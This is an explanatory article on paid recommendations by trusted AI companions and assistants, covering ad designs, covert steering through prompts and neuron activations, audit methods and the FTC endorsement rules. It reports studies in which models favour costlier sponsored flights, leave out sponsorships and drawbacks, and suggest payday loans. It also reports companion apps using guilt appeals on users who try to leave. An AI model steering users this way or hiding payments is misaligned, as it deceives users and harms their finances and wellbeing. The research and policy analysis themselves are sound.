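# Paid recommendations by an AI the user trusts: disclosure rules and their limits

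## Trusted AI systems and paid recommendations

A paid recommendation by an AI system is a suggestion to buy or use something, made in or around a conversation, that someone with an interest in the sale pays for or otherwise rewards. The money usually goes to the operator, the company that offers the system to the public and can instruct it. Doctors, radio hosts and social media influencers have all taken money from the makers of things they recommended, and consumer law has mostly responded by requiring them to disclose it. Paid recommendations came to AI systems in earnest in 2026, when OpenAI put advertising into its assistant, ChatGPT. By then many people confided in chatbots, and some considered one a friend.

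In a hypothetical case, a user has talked every night for eight months to a companion chatbot, an AI system built to sustain a social or emotional relationship. They talk mostly about the user's poor sleep. One night the chatbot recommends a particular mattress. The maker pays the chatbot's operator 8% of each sale, or $120 on this $1,500 mattress. The mattress may be good, but the operator would have earned nothing if the chatbot had suggested drinking less coffee, seeing a doctor or keeping the old bed for another year.

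### The forms a payment can take

The mattress maker could have paid to reach the user in other ways. The mildest is a labelled ad under the companion's reply, which leaves the reply unchanged. A sponsored item inside the answer goes further, because the maker pays to be among the mattresses the companion names, and any label has to be attached to a phrase within the text. Under a commission, as in the invented case, the operator earns money only when the user buys, and the screen can show nothing that looks like an ad. A sponsored agent is a separate chatbot that represents the seller. The user clicks an ad and then talks to that chatbot instead of the companion.

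The operator can also promote its own products. The companion might suggest that a premium plan, with longer memory and a soothing voice, would help with the bad nights. No outsider pays for that suggestion, but the operator keeps the whole price rather than 8% of it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, treat this as a separate legal problem. They would address paid advertising through disclosure and a platform's favouring of its own products through antitrust enforcement. They also account for outsiders who alter web pages or product descriptions to influence the system without paying the operator, which is a matter for security teams.

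One definition of commercial influence is the probability that the system recommends a product with the commercial arrangement in place, minus the probability without it, for the same user in the same conversation. Under this definition, the arrangement can influence the user even if the system never names a product. An AI companion might frame months of poor sleep as a bedding problem, steer the user towards a shop and away from a clinic, or shape what the user wants over a long period. A disclosure label can be placed next to a brand name, but it is hard to say where a label for the framing would go.

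### Relational trust

Relational trust rests on a felt personal relationship built over many exchanges, not on checking each claim. People trust a search engine, by contrast, because they know from experience that it tends to find what they want, and they see rival links side by side and open a few to judge for themselves. The user in the mattress case has one suggestion and judges it largely by where it came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising* points out that many people treat ChatGPT as a personal adviser, so its suggestions carry more weight than sponsored links on a results page. A chatbot's operator also has more information about the user. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* compares a search engine, which may have a record that someone wants a hotel, with a chatbot, which may have details of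 their family, budget and dislike of long flights.

Confiding in a chatbot does a lot to build the user's bond with it, partly because sharing and closeness reinforce each other. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how people grow close. Repeated contact leads people to share more about themselves, which brings them closer and prompts them to share more. This happens easily with chatbots, since users often tell them things they would not tell another person. Early chatbots followed scripts and repeated themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that current ones can draw on stored conversations, which lets the process continue from one session to the next.

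Habit can also build trust. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an interview study of 14 users of the companion app Replika who talked to it daily, for minutes or hours, some of them before bed or while they worked. Its replies were warm, affirming and apparently free of judgement at any hour, which few human friends can manage. Operators of companion apps typically earn from engagement, so they have a reason to cultivate the bond. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional tactics, such as guilt appeals, when users tried to leave.

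People who already use AI companions may begin to bond with a new chatbot after only three weekly sessions. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot made for the study. At first, participants saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it began to converge on their views of the companion. But participants' feelings about their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, so someone who had never had a companion might take much longer to form a bond, or never form one.

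The type of system matters too. In surveys that De Freitas reports, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Relational trust is therefore strongest in companions, and an argument about the mattress case applies less strongly to somebody asking ChatGPT about mattresses. The distinction is not sharp, though, because some people deliberately steer general-purpose assistants into a relationship.

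### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support depend heavily on the wording of the survey question. In recent US surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% use them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, got much larger numbers in April and May 2025 by asking 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 whether they had ever used an AI companion. It found that 72% had, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI over a real person for a conversation about something important or serious. That is about as close as these surveys come to measuring trust. Worldwide, De Freitas puts Character.AI at 28 million active users and Replika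 at 2.5 million.

Evidence on trust in AI advice is more indirect. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health questions. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI usage data in which work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests and advice overtook writing. However, people can ask for advice without trusting it. Nguyen and colleagues examined reliance more directly by reading 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 63.2% of the conversations, they found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, a category that includes deferring important judgements to the system. These signs appeared in only 9.8% of the users' turns, scattered through otherwise ordinary chat. Because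 the donors were volunteers, the 63.2% figure should not be generalised to all users.

### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said it would be dystopian for ChatGPT to tell people what to buy. The ads began on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, while more expensive plans stayed ad-free. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier ads the user responded to. It promises to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers the user's intent over several turns and runs the ad auction. Advertisers pay per thousand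 views or per click.

OpenAI expanded its ChatGPT ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, to Britain, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and then across Europe. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. It also reports over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on paid and unpaid plans combined.

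Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an article for the Brookings Institution. They and a fourth researcher, Ro Encarnación, had built 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, and Communicate Online reports the results. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers over more than 127,000 conversations, or roughly three ads per hundred conversations. Lower-income accounts received more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. If that ratio holds across the range, an account $50,000 richer has only a little over a third of the odds. The team found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The team also could not explain the income pattern, which might come from advertisers' targeting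 or from the conversations the accounts produced.

How often ads appear also varies by subject. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that ads were also becoming more common in retail chats among US desktop users.

The audit found the ads clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. Since September, OpenAI has been testing more conversational ads with select US advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can open a labelled chat with a business's Sponsored Agent, explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and follow a link to the seller's site. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this chat is distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers and separate from the original conversation.

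OpenAI's rules on subject matter have also changed. In February it kept ads away from conversations on sensitive or regulated topics, including health and mental health. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by 12 August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Rules on what an advertiser may sell are separate from rules on which conversations an ad may appear beside. Both matter in the mattress example, because a mattress is an ordinary household product but the conversation is about a health problem.

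*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google has sold ads around AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages, on desktop since May 2025 and had extended the ads to eleven more countries by that December. These ads can appear above or below the summary and, in some markets, within it. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' public documentation as of May 2026 and found no paid advertising product inside Gemini or inside Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its Copilot assistant, chooses them based on the whole session, and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation. Meta offers a shopping mode in Meta AI and may use people's conversations with it to personalise ads across its platforms, but its documents disclose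 no paid placement in the chat itself.

None of the systems in that survey openly sold placement within the text of its answers, but smaller chatbots had already tried it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment that put ads in chatbot replies, modelled its prompts on chatbots that were trying this at the time. The mattress case goes further than the documented practices of the largest assistants because it combines a commission with the kind of system users become most attached to.

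AI products are moving from giving shopping advice to carrying out purchases. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have built checkout or purchasing tools into theirs. Qiu and Mei describe agentic commerce, in which an AI agent compares products and carries out steps of the purchase for the user, as the next commercial frontier. The sources and shops the agent chooses early on can largely determine what the user ends up with.

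### Disclosure and what it assumes

Disclosure is the law's usual answer to paid advice, partly because it costs little and partly because regulators don't have to judge the product. The seller can keep selling, and the buyer decides after being told of the payment. Users must then protect themselves by noticing the disclosure, understanding it and discounting the advice accordingly. If they fail at any step, the disclosure doesn't protect them. If each step had an independent 70% success rate, for example, only about a third of users would complete all three.

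A disclosure is harder to notice in a chat than on a page of search results. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes, based on earlier research, that users can miss sponsored recommendations in chatbot replies even when a disclosure accompanies them. Users who do notice the word "Sponsored" may still misunderstand it. They might think the maker paid for a mention of a mattress the companion would have picked anyway, and miss the more important fact that the operator earns $120 if they buy it and nothing if they choose any other remedy for bad sleep.

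Discounting advice means giving it less weight, by roughly the right amount. Most people can do this with a salesman on commission because they already weigh his claims one by one. Relational trust makes it harder. The user has a general confidence in the companion but no separate estimate of how reliable it is on mattresses, and discounting one suggestion may feel like doubting a friend. An agent with authority to buy raises an earlier problem, because it may order the mattress before anyone sees a disclosure label.

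## How a payment changes what an AI recommends

A sponsorship label has to be attached to something on the screen, such as a box, a link or a paragraph. Some payments produce an item like that. Others only make the model more likely to name one brand over another, so the answer looks like any other answer. In general, payments that affect deeper parts of the system leave less to label.

### Ads beside the answer or between its paragraphs

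When ads appear in a separate box, like the ones under ChatGPT's answers, there is an obvious place for the label. The payment doesn't affect the recommendation as long as the operator keeps the ad system separate from the model, but users have to take the operator's word for that.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing ads inside the answer without letting advertisers change its wording. The model first writes an ad-free reply, and advertisers then compete to place finished ads in the gaps between its passages. Because the ads are written in advance, the operator can check them for false claims before showing them and mark them clearly. Advertisers never see the conversation. They bid on broad categories such as hotels or food, and the operator estimates how well each category fits the text around each gap. The operator then scores each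 ad by multiplying its bid by that fit.

Suppose a companion chatbot's reply about bad sleep has room for one ad, after a paragraph on old mattresses. The operator rates how well each category fits that spot, giving bedding 60%, wellness apps 30% and coffee 10%. A mattress maker bids $0.50 per showing on bedding, a meditation app bids $0.80 on wellness apps, and a decaf brand bids $1.00 on coffee. Multiplying each bid by its category's fit gives scores of $0.30, $0.24 and $0.10, so the mattress maker wins even though it bid the least.

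The price comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which a winner pays whatever its presence costs the other bidders. Without the mattress maker, the meditation app would have won a gap worth $0.24 to it, so the mattress maker pays $0.24. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, which leaves it little reason to bid anything other than what the ad is worth to it. (With broad categories this holds only approximately.)

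The auction is designed to maximise the combined gains of the advertisers and the operator. It accounts for the user's interests only through the fit score, and an ad for a bad mattress can fit a paragraph about mattresses perfectly. The auction also leaves out options that nobody bids to promote, such as seeing a doctor or keeping the old bed.

### Paying for what the model reads

Many assistants search for products before they answer, and a payment can change which products come back and in what order. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of advertising on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which AI agents call outside tools such as a shop's product search. They found signs of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had no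 label and also didn't name the advertiser, give a reason for the ad's selection, state the commercial relationship or stand apart from unpaid results.

A paid search result is a distinct item, so the server can label it. But the label reaches the model as text, mixed in with the rest of the result, and the model may leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard mark on each paid item, which the user's app could display whatever the model wrote. The mark still wouldn't show whether the payment had changed anything, because an operator can add affiliate links, which earn a commission on a sale, to results that would have appeared anyway. Most of the ads that server operators placed themselves were affiliate links.

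Labels affect AI agents as well as people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to choose the tagged item. According to their summary, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma (2026) found that this effect weakens when the agent is told it works for a booking platform. A seller who labels honestly may therefore lose sales to one who doesn't, and the label helps users least when their agent works for someone else.

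### Auctions for the text itself

An advertiser can also pay to be written into the answer. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes an auction for each paragraph of a reply. The system ranks ads by relevance, bid and likelihood of a click. It adds the winning ad to the material the model reads, and the model writes a paragraph that features it. The operator knows which ad went into which paragraph, so it could label the paragraph, but the reader would still have to guess which claims in it came from the advertiser.

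*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) describes an auction in which ads compete with unpaid sources, such as Wikipedia pages, to be the source for each passage of the model's answer. A higher bid raises the probability that the model uses the advertiser's text. To keep out irrelevant ads, the auction sets a minimum bid equal to the value of the unpaid source divided by the ad's relevance. If the unpaid source is worth 0.12 on the auction's scale, an ad with a relevance of 0.4 must bid at least 0.30 per click, while one with a relevance of 0.1 must bid at least 1.20. This should keep car insurance ads out of a conversation about insomnia. It is much less effective against mattress ads, because the paper measures quality by how closely the answer resembles the ad-free version, and a mattress is relevant to sleep whether or not the user needs one.

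Other designs hold an auction for each token (a word or part of a word). Advertisers bid to shift the probabilities of the next token, and the system combines their preferences. The operator then can't attribute any sentence to a single advertiser, so it could do little more than label the whole answer as sponsored.

### Instructions, training and internal activations

The easiest method is for the operator to tell the model what to favour in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and that users normally can't see. Adding one line about preferred airlines can change what the assistant recommends, and the recommendation still appears in its usual voice. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that sponsorship labels assume an ad people can observe, whereas this influence acts on the process that produces the assistant's own answer. The operator at least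 knows that the instruction exists and could put a notice on every recommendation it might affect.

Training leaves less evidence than prompting, because the system prompt may contain nothing commercial. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. An earlier field study reported that Javo turned 21.6% more engaged website visitors into customers than a general-purpose model with the same tools. Tannenbaum wrote both papers, and his company is commercially tied to Javo, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Training is too slow for ads that change with every question, but it could suit a lasting arrangement, such as an AI companion that promotes its operator's own premium plan.

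A payment can also alter the model while it is writing. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the neurons that contribute most to a model's producing a brand name, then doubles their activity as the model generates an answer. Advertisers buy a number of neurons, and the user's prompt stays the same. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no payment, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. At a price of 0.372, on a scale where a click is worth at most 1 to the advertiser, the system amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer gives more detail and a link to the charity's website. At 0.4191 it amplifies 700, and the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer. The researchers tested this only on small open models, and no company is known to sell it. If one did, the system would contain no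 ad text for a label to mark.

### Testing models with a sponsored flight

Researchers have tested the instruction route most thoroughly. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation to describe seven situations in which a company's interests conflict with a user's. It then reports three experiments covering those situations.

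| Situation | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, one of them sponsored and dearer | Recommending the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up the sponsor | Every model did so in some trials |
| The model describes both products | Lying or embellishing | No false facts found, but some models consistently praised the sponsor more |
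| Users might hesitate if they knew of the sponsorship | Not mentioning it | Models left it out 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback | Hiding it | Models left out the price 21% of the time on average |
| The model can do a task that a sponsor charges for | Sending the user to the sponsor | All ten models tested solved the problem, but seven sometimes advertised the sponsor too |
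| The sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommending it | Nine of ten models suggested payday lenders at least 60% of the time |

The first five rows come from flight-booking trials. The system prompt made the model a travel assistant and, in one version, asked it to "prioritize displaying flights" from three randomly chosen sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and could choose a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The sponsored flight cost at least 1.7 times as much, and usually more than double. The model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying the instruction. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, user profile and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned before answering).

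Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

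Users who seemed wealthy, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer, such as warehouse and fast-food workers. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, but the paper gives three different rates for its poorer users: 27% in the introduction, 0% in the results and 8% in an appendix. Only the 8% figure, paired with 65% for wealthy users, fits the model's reported average of 37% and gap of 57 points.

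In the profiles, the wealthy users were mostly flying to concerts, holidays and retreats, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or a problem at work, so the models may have been responding partly to the reason for the trip as well as to wealth.

However, the user's wealth seems to affect recommendations more than the size of the commission does. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the experiments on twelve models, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo exact figures for the user's funds and the operator's commission. Sponsored recommendations rose from about 70% for a user with $5,000 to about 90% for one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the rate. If companion chatbots behave the same way, the operator's request to favour the mattress would influence the recommendation, but it would make little difference whether the mattress maker paid 8% or 20%.

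### How often models mention the sponsor

In the second flight experiment, the user asked to book a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time across all settings (the 94% in the paper's abstract is its highest rate in any single setting), and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found that when the models brought up the alternative, GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 89% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%, but Grok 4.1 Fast in only a little over a third.

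The model that promoted sponsored flights most strongly was also among the most open about the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended these flights least often in the first experiment and never described them more favourably than the user's choice, but it almost never said they were sponsored. A company that trains a model to put users first can't assume the model will also disclose sponsorships.

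The paper's word "concealment" is a little strong for this, because the prompts neither asked the models to disclose the sponsorship nor told them to hide it. An explicit instruction to disclose might work well, but the study didn't test one. Telling models to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

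Assistants behave quite differently without a sponsor. Tannenbaum examined 279 first replies by GPT-family models to people who seemed to be asking what to buy. Of these, 63 contained recommendation phrases and 109 contained qualifications such as "it depends", but none contained a phrase from his list of sales steps, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". But in a 2026 sample, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in 9.52% of cases where the question itself mentioned buying or booking.

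Tannenbaum concludes that ChatGPT acts more like a buyer's adviser than a salesperson. The evidence is limited, since counting phrases is a crude measure of selling and his company has an interest in showing that merchants need specialist sales agents. His conclusion is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because none of the conversations he analyzed was known to involve a sponsor. In a small pilot, Tannenbaum tested GPT-5 nano on five invented cases. When told to act as a sales representative, it proposed a concrete next step in all five, and in one it recommended a 24-month office contract to a buyer who might outgrow the space in six months. When it acted as a general assistant, it proposed a concrete next step in two. The adviser-like manner is a default that an operator can change with a few lines of text.

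### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations through their own instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the researchers added about thirty tokens to the user's message, requesting a neutral table of every flight followed by the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

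The table probably contributed less than the title suggests. In another version of the request, telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule was enough alone to cut the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%. Giving the model a rule that left no room for favouring a sponsor helped most.

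This is hard to apply to the mattress case. A user can ask for the cheapest mattress, but the more important choice is whether to buy a mattress, drink less coffee or see a doctor, and those options can't be compared by price. The user must also suspect that there is something to guard against, and someone who sees the companion as a friend may never think to ask.

Harmful products are a separate problem. When users described urgent money troubles, such as rent due in a few days that they couldn't cover or a brother's insulin they couldn't afford, the two OpenAI models mentioned payday loans in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The keyword search behind these figures also counted warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated them by less than 2%. The researchers argue that a comparison table wouldn't help people in this position,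 which seems plausible, but they never tested asking for one on the loan questions. In the original study, Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, so a model can refuse to promote such loans even when its instructions encourage it.

### Relying on the model to disclose

A rule that leaves disclosure to the model would often fail, at least with models like these and without an explicit instruction to disclose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that most people didn't notice when a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, so buyers are unlikely to make up for a missing disclosure. Whatever the law requires, it makes more sense for the operator's software to display the disclosure outside the generated text, because the operator knows about the payment and controls the screen.

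Disclosure works well for ad boxes, inserted ads and paid search results. For a paid instruction, the app could show a fixed notice that the operator earns a commission on certain brands. The notice would be true, but the user couldn't tell from it whether this particular recommendation would have been different without the money. A notice would have the same limit if the payment changed the AI's training or activations.

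### What an outside auditor would need

To tell whether a payment changed the recommendations, a tester has to compare what the system recommends with and without the commercial arrangement. Someone with an ordinary account sees only one version. They might notice that an AI companion recommends one mattress brand suspiciously often, but the cause could be a sponsor, the brand's popularity in the training data or the quality of the product. Qiu and Mei note that software can reliably spot ads that a model has written into an answer, but that the evidence doesn't extend to subtler framing, such as treating bad sleep as a bedding problem.

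An auditor would therefore need access to the operator's instructions, its list of sponsors and payment terms, the items the model retrieved and any bids attached to them, and a record of any changes to the model's activations. They would also need to run the same conversations without the paid arrangement. This is easy if the arrangement is a line in the system prompt, but if the model was trained to sell, it requires a version from before that training, which the operator may not have kept. The auditor would also need some proof that the system being tested is the one the public uses.

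The tests have to be fairly large. With 100 trials, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes roughly 400 conversations with the payment arrangement and 400 without it. Auditors must also separate bias from malfunction. *TourMart* (2026), a tool for auditing AI travel agents that earn commission, first checks for faults such as refusals, repetitive messages and leaked internal codes, so that it doesn't count a broken reply as commercial steering.

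Researchers usually have another model score the answers, and these judges can disagree widely. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three judges scored the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. One judge classified 5% of replies as hiding the sponsorship, while another classified 33% that way. At one stage the researchers let a judge see the model's private reasoning, which quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, although the user would never have seen it, and the measured rate of concealment was 3%. An audit report should therefore include the full replies and the scoring instructions, so that others can check the result.

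None of these tests accounts for a companion chatbot's history with its user. A flight-booking test starts from a blank conversation, while the user in the mattress case has eight months of stored chats that may shape what the companion recommends and how it words the recommendation. An auditor with a new account would miss any such influence. Realistic tests would need long histories, either invented or donated by users, and the donated ones would contain confidences that people don't expect an inspector to read.

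## The FTC's endorsement rules applied to AI

The main US federal law against hidden payments for recommendations is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The ban on deceptive practices is nearly ninety years old and doesn't mention chatbots, so the FTC has to apply its general tests for unfairness and deception to them.

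A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC has used this test since 1984, according to the trade news site PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Omissions can also mislead, so a companion chatbot could deceive a user by recommending the mattress without mentioning the commission, even if everything it said about the mattress was true. Unfairness is a separate ground that doesn't require deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

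The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies Section 5 to paid endorsements. The Guides interpret the statute but are not binding, so the FTC would still have to prove that an operator who ignored them acted unfairly or deceptively under Section 5. They are useful mainly for their dozens of worked examples, which give companies a fair idea of what the agency would pursue, though none of the examples involves a chatbot.

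### Whether a companion is an endorser

The FTC defines an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings or experiences of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution." On this wording, the FTC would have to show that users are likely to take a companion chatbot's mattress suggestion as the view of someone other than the advertiser, but not that the chatbot actually has opinions.

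A user can hear "I think this would help your back" as the companion's own judgement even if, as an operator could object, adults know they are talking to software and don't believe there is an individual behind it. The operator is also an institution separate from the mattress maker, so if users take the suggestion as the operator's finding, it is an endorsement by the operator, regardless of what the companion is.

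In one of the FTC's examples, a tyre manufacturer hires a well-known racing driver for its commercials. The commercials count as endorsements even if the driver never claims to be giving a personal view, because viewers know the speaker mainly as a driver and assume the driver believes in the tyres. An announcer whom the public knows only as a drug company's spokesperson is not an endorser. A user who has talked to an AI companion every night for eight months probably sees it as a companion first and a salesperson second, if at all, which makes it more like the driver. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, labelled chatbots that represent a seller, are closer to the announcer.

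The Guides include an example about a "dog influencer" with a large social media following. If a manufacturer gives the dog's owner a year's worth of dog food coupons and asks for the brand to appear in the dog's feed, the resulting posts are endorsements. The FTC looks at the arrangement between the owner and the manufacturer, not the dog's opinion of the food, and it could treat a chatbot's operator the same way.

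The endorsement rules are probably weakest when the operator promotes its own premium plan, where it keeps the whole price. The operator is then the advertiser, and if users take the companion to be speaking for the operator, there is no endorsement. The FTC could argue that the companion appears to be an individual with its own view. In one of the FTC's examples, a trampoline manufacturer deceptively runs a review site under the name of an apparently independent institute. But a companion inside the operator's own app conceals the advertiser much less, since users know which company made it.

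### Whether users expect the payment

An endorser must disclose a connection to the seller if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience doesn't reasonably expect it. This is a material connection. The endorser has to disclose it even if most of the audience already expects it, as long as "a significant minority" does not. The FTC doesn't attach a percentage to that phrase. Its examples show how much depends on the setting:

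| Endorsement | Disclosure required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A film star praises the taste of a food in a TV commercial | No | Viewers expect the star to earn a fee or royalty |
| A podcast host reads an obvious commercial | No | Listeners expect payment |
| A physician praises an anti-snoring product in a TV ad for an ordinary fee | No | Viewers expect a reasonable fee |
| The same physician earns a percentage of sales | Yes | Viewers don't expect a share of sales |
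| A tennis player praises an eye clinic on a talk show under a paid contract | Yes | Viewers may not realise the clinic is paying |
| A blogger reviews coffee makers and earns money through links to shops | Yes | The commission could affect how far readers trust the reviews |

The example in the Guides closest to the mattress case is the physician who promotes an anti-snoring product for a percentage of sales. The physician appears in an obvious advertisement, whereas the companion suggests the mattress in a private conversation about sleeping badly, where the user has less reason to expect any payment. Under the current Guides, the operator would almost certainly have to disclose the 8% commission.

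But as ads spread through ChatGPT and its competitors, more people may assume that somebody has paid for whatever an AI system suggests. The film star example implies that the duty to disclose could then eventually lapse. This would be a strange result, because users would lose the notice just as paid suggestions became routine. The significant-minority standard makes it unlikely to happen soon. Operators also slow this change in expectations when they promise, as OpenAI does, that ads don't influence answers.

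The notice doesn't have to give complete details, but it must explain the connection well enough for people to judge its significance. In one example, a reviewer discloses receiving a 99-cent app for free but not a $50 payment. The disclosure is inadequate because readers would assume the app was all the reviewer got. By the same reasoning, the word "Sponsored" may be too vague to disclose a commission. "We earn a commission if you buy this mattress" would be much better, and the operator probably wouldn't need to mention the $120.

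### One notice at sign-up or one for each recommendation

Disclosures must be clear and conspicuous, which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. In interactive media such as social networks and websites, they should also be unavoidable. An influencer who discloses a sponsor only on a profile page fails this test because people who see the paid posts could easily miss the disclosure. Putting the disclosure behind a link labelled "more" also fails if the endorsement is visible without a click.

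A notice at sign-up has the same weakness as the profile page, and in the mattress case it would also be eight months old. The FTC took a similar position in July 2026 in a proposed policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough under the proposal, and a one-time notice that later moves into the fine print probably wouldn't be either. The proposal calls for more prominent and persistent notice the further a system departs from what users expect. A sales commission is far from what users expect of a friendly companion, so the safest reading is that each paid recommendation needs its own notice.

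The disclosure also has to suit the medium. If the companion speaks the recommendation aloud, the disclosure should be audible, and a label on a screen the user can't see wouldn't count. If the operator aims its promotions at a particular group, such as older people, the FTC judges the disclosure by how well members of that group would understand it.

Under the FTC's rules, nothing else in the message may contradict or weaken the disclosure. Advertisers can easily meet this requirement in a television commercial because they approve every word. An AI companion could display a clear label and then weaken it by adding that it would never recommend anything it didn't believe in. The operator would have to control the surrounding conversation as well as the notice, including what the companion replies when the user asks whether the commission influenced the recommendation.

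### Honest opinions and experience

Endorsements must reflect the honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience of the endorser. Experience is the simplest to apply to a chatbot. If an advertisement presents an endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must use it. In one FTC example, an ad is deceptive because a radio DJ talks about enjoying a particular coffee maker in the morning but has used it only at the manufacturer's demonstration. An AI companion that claims to sleep well on a mattress doesn't sleep at all, so the claim would be false even with a sponsorship label.

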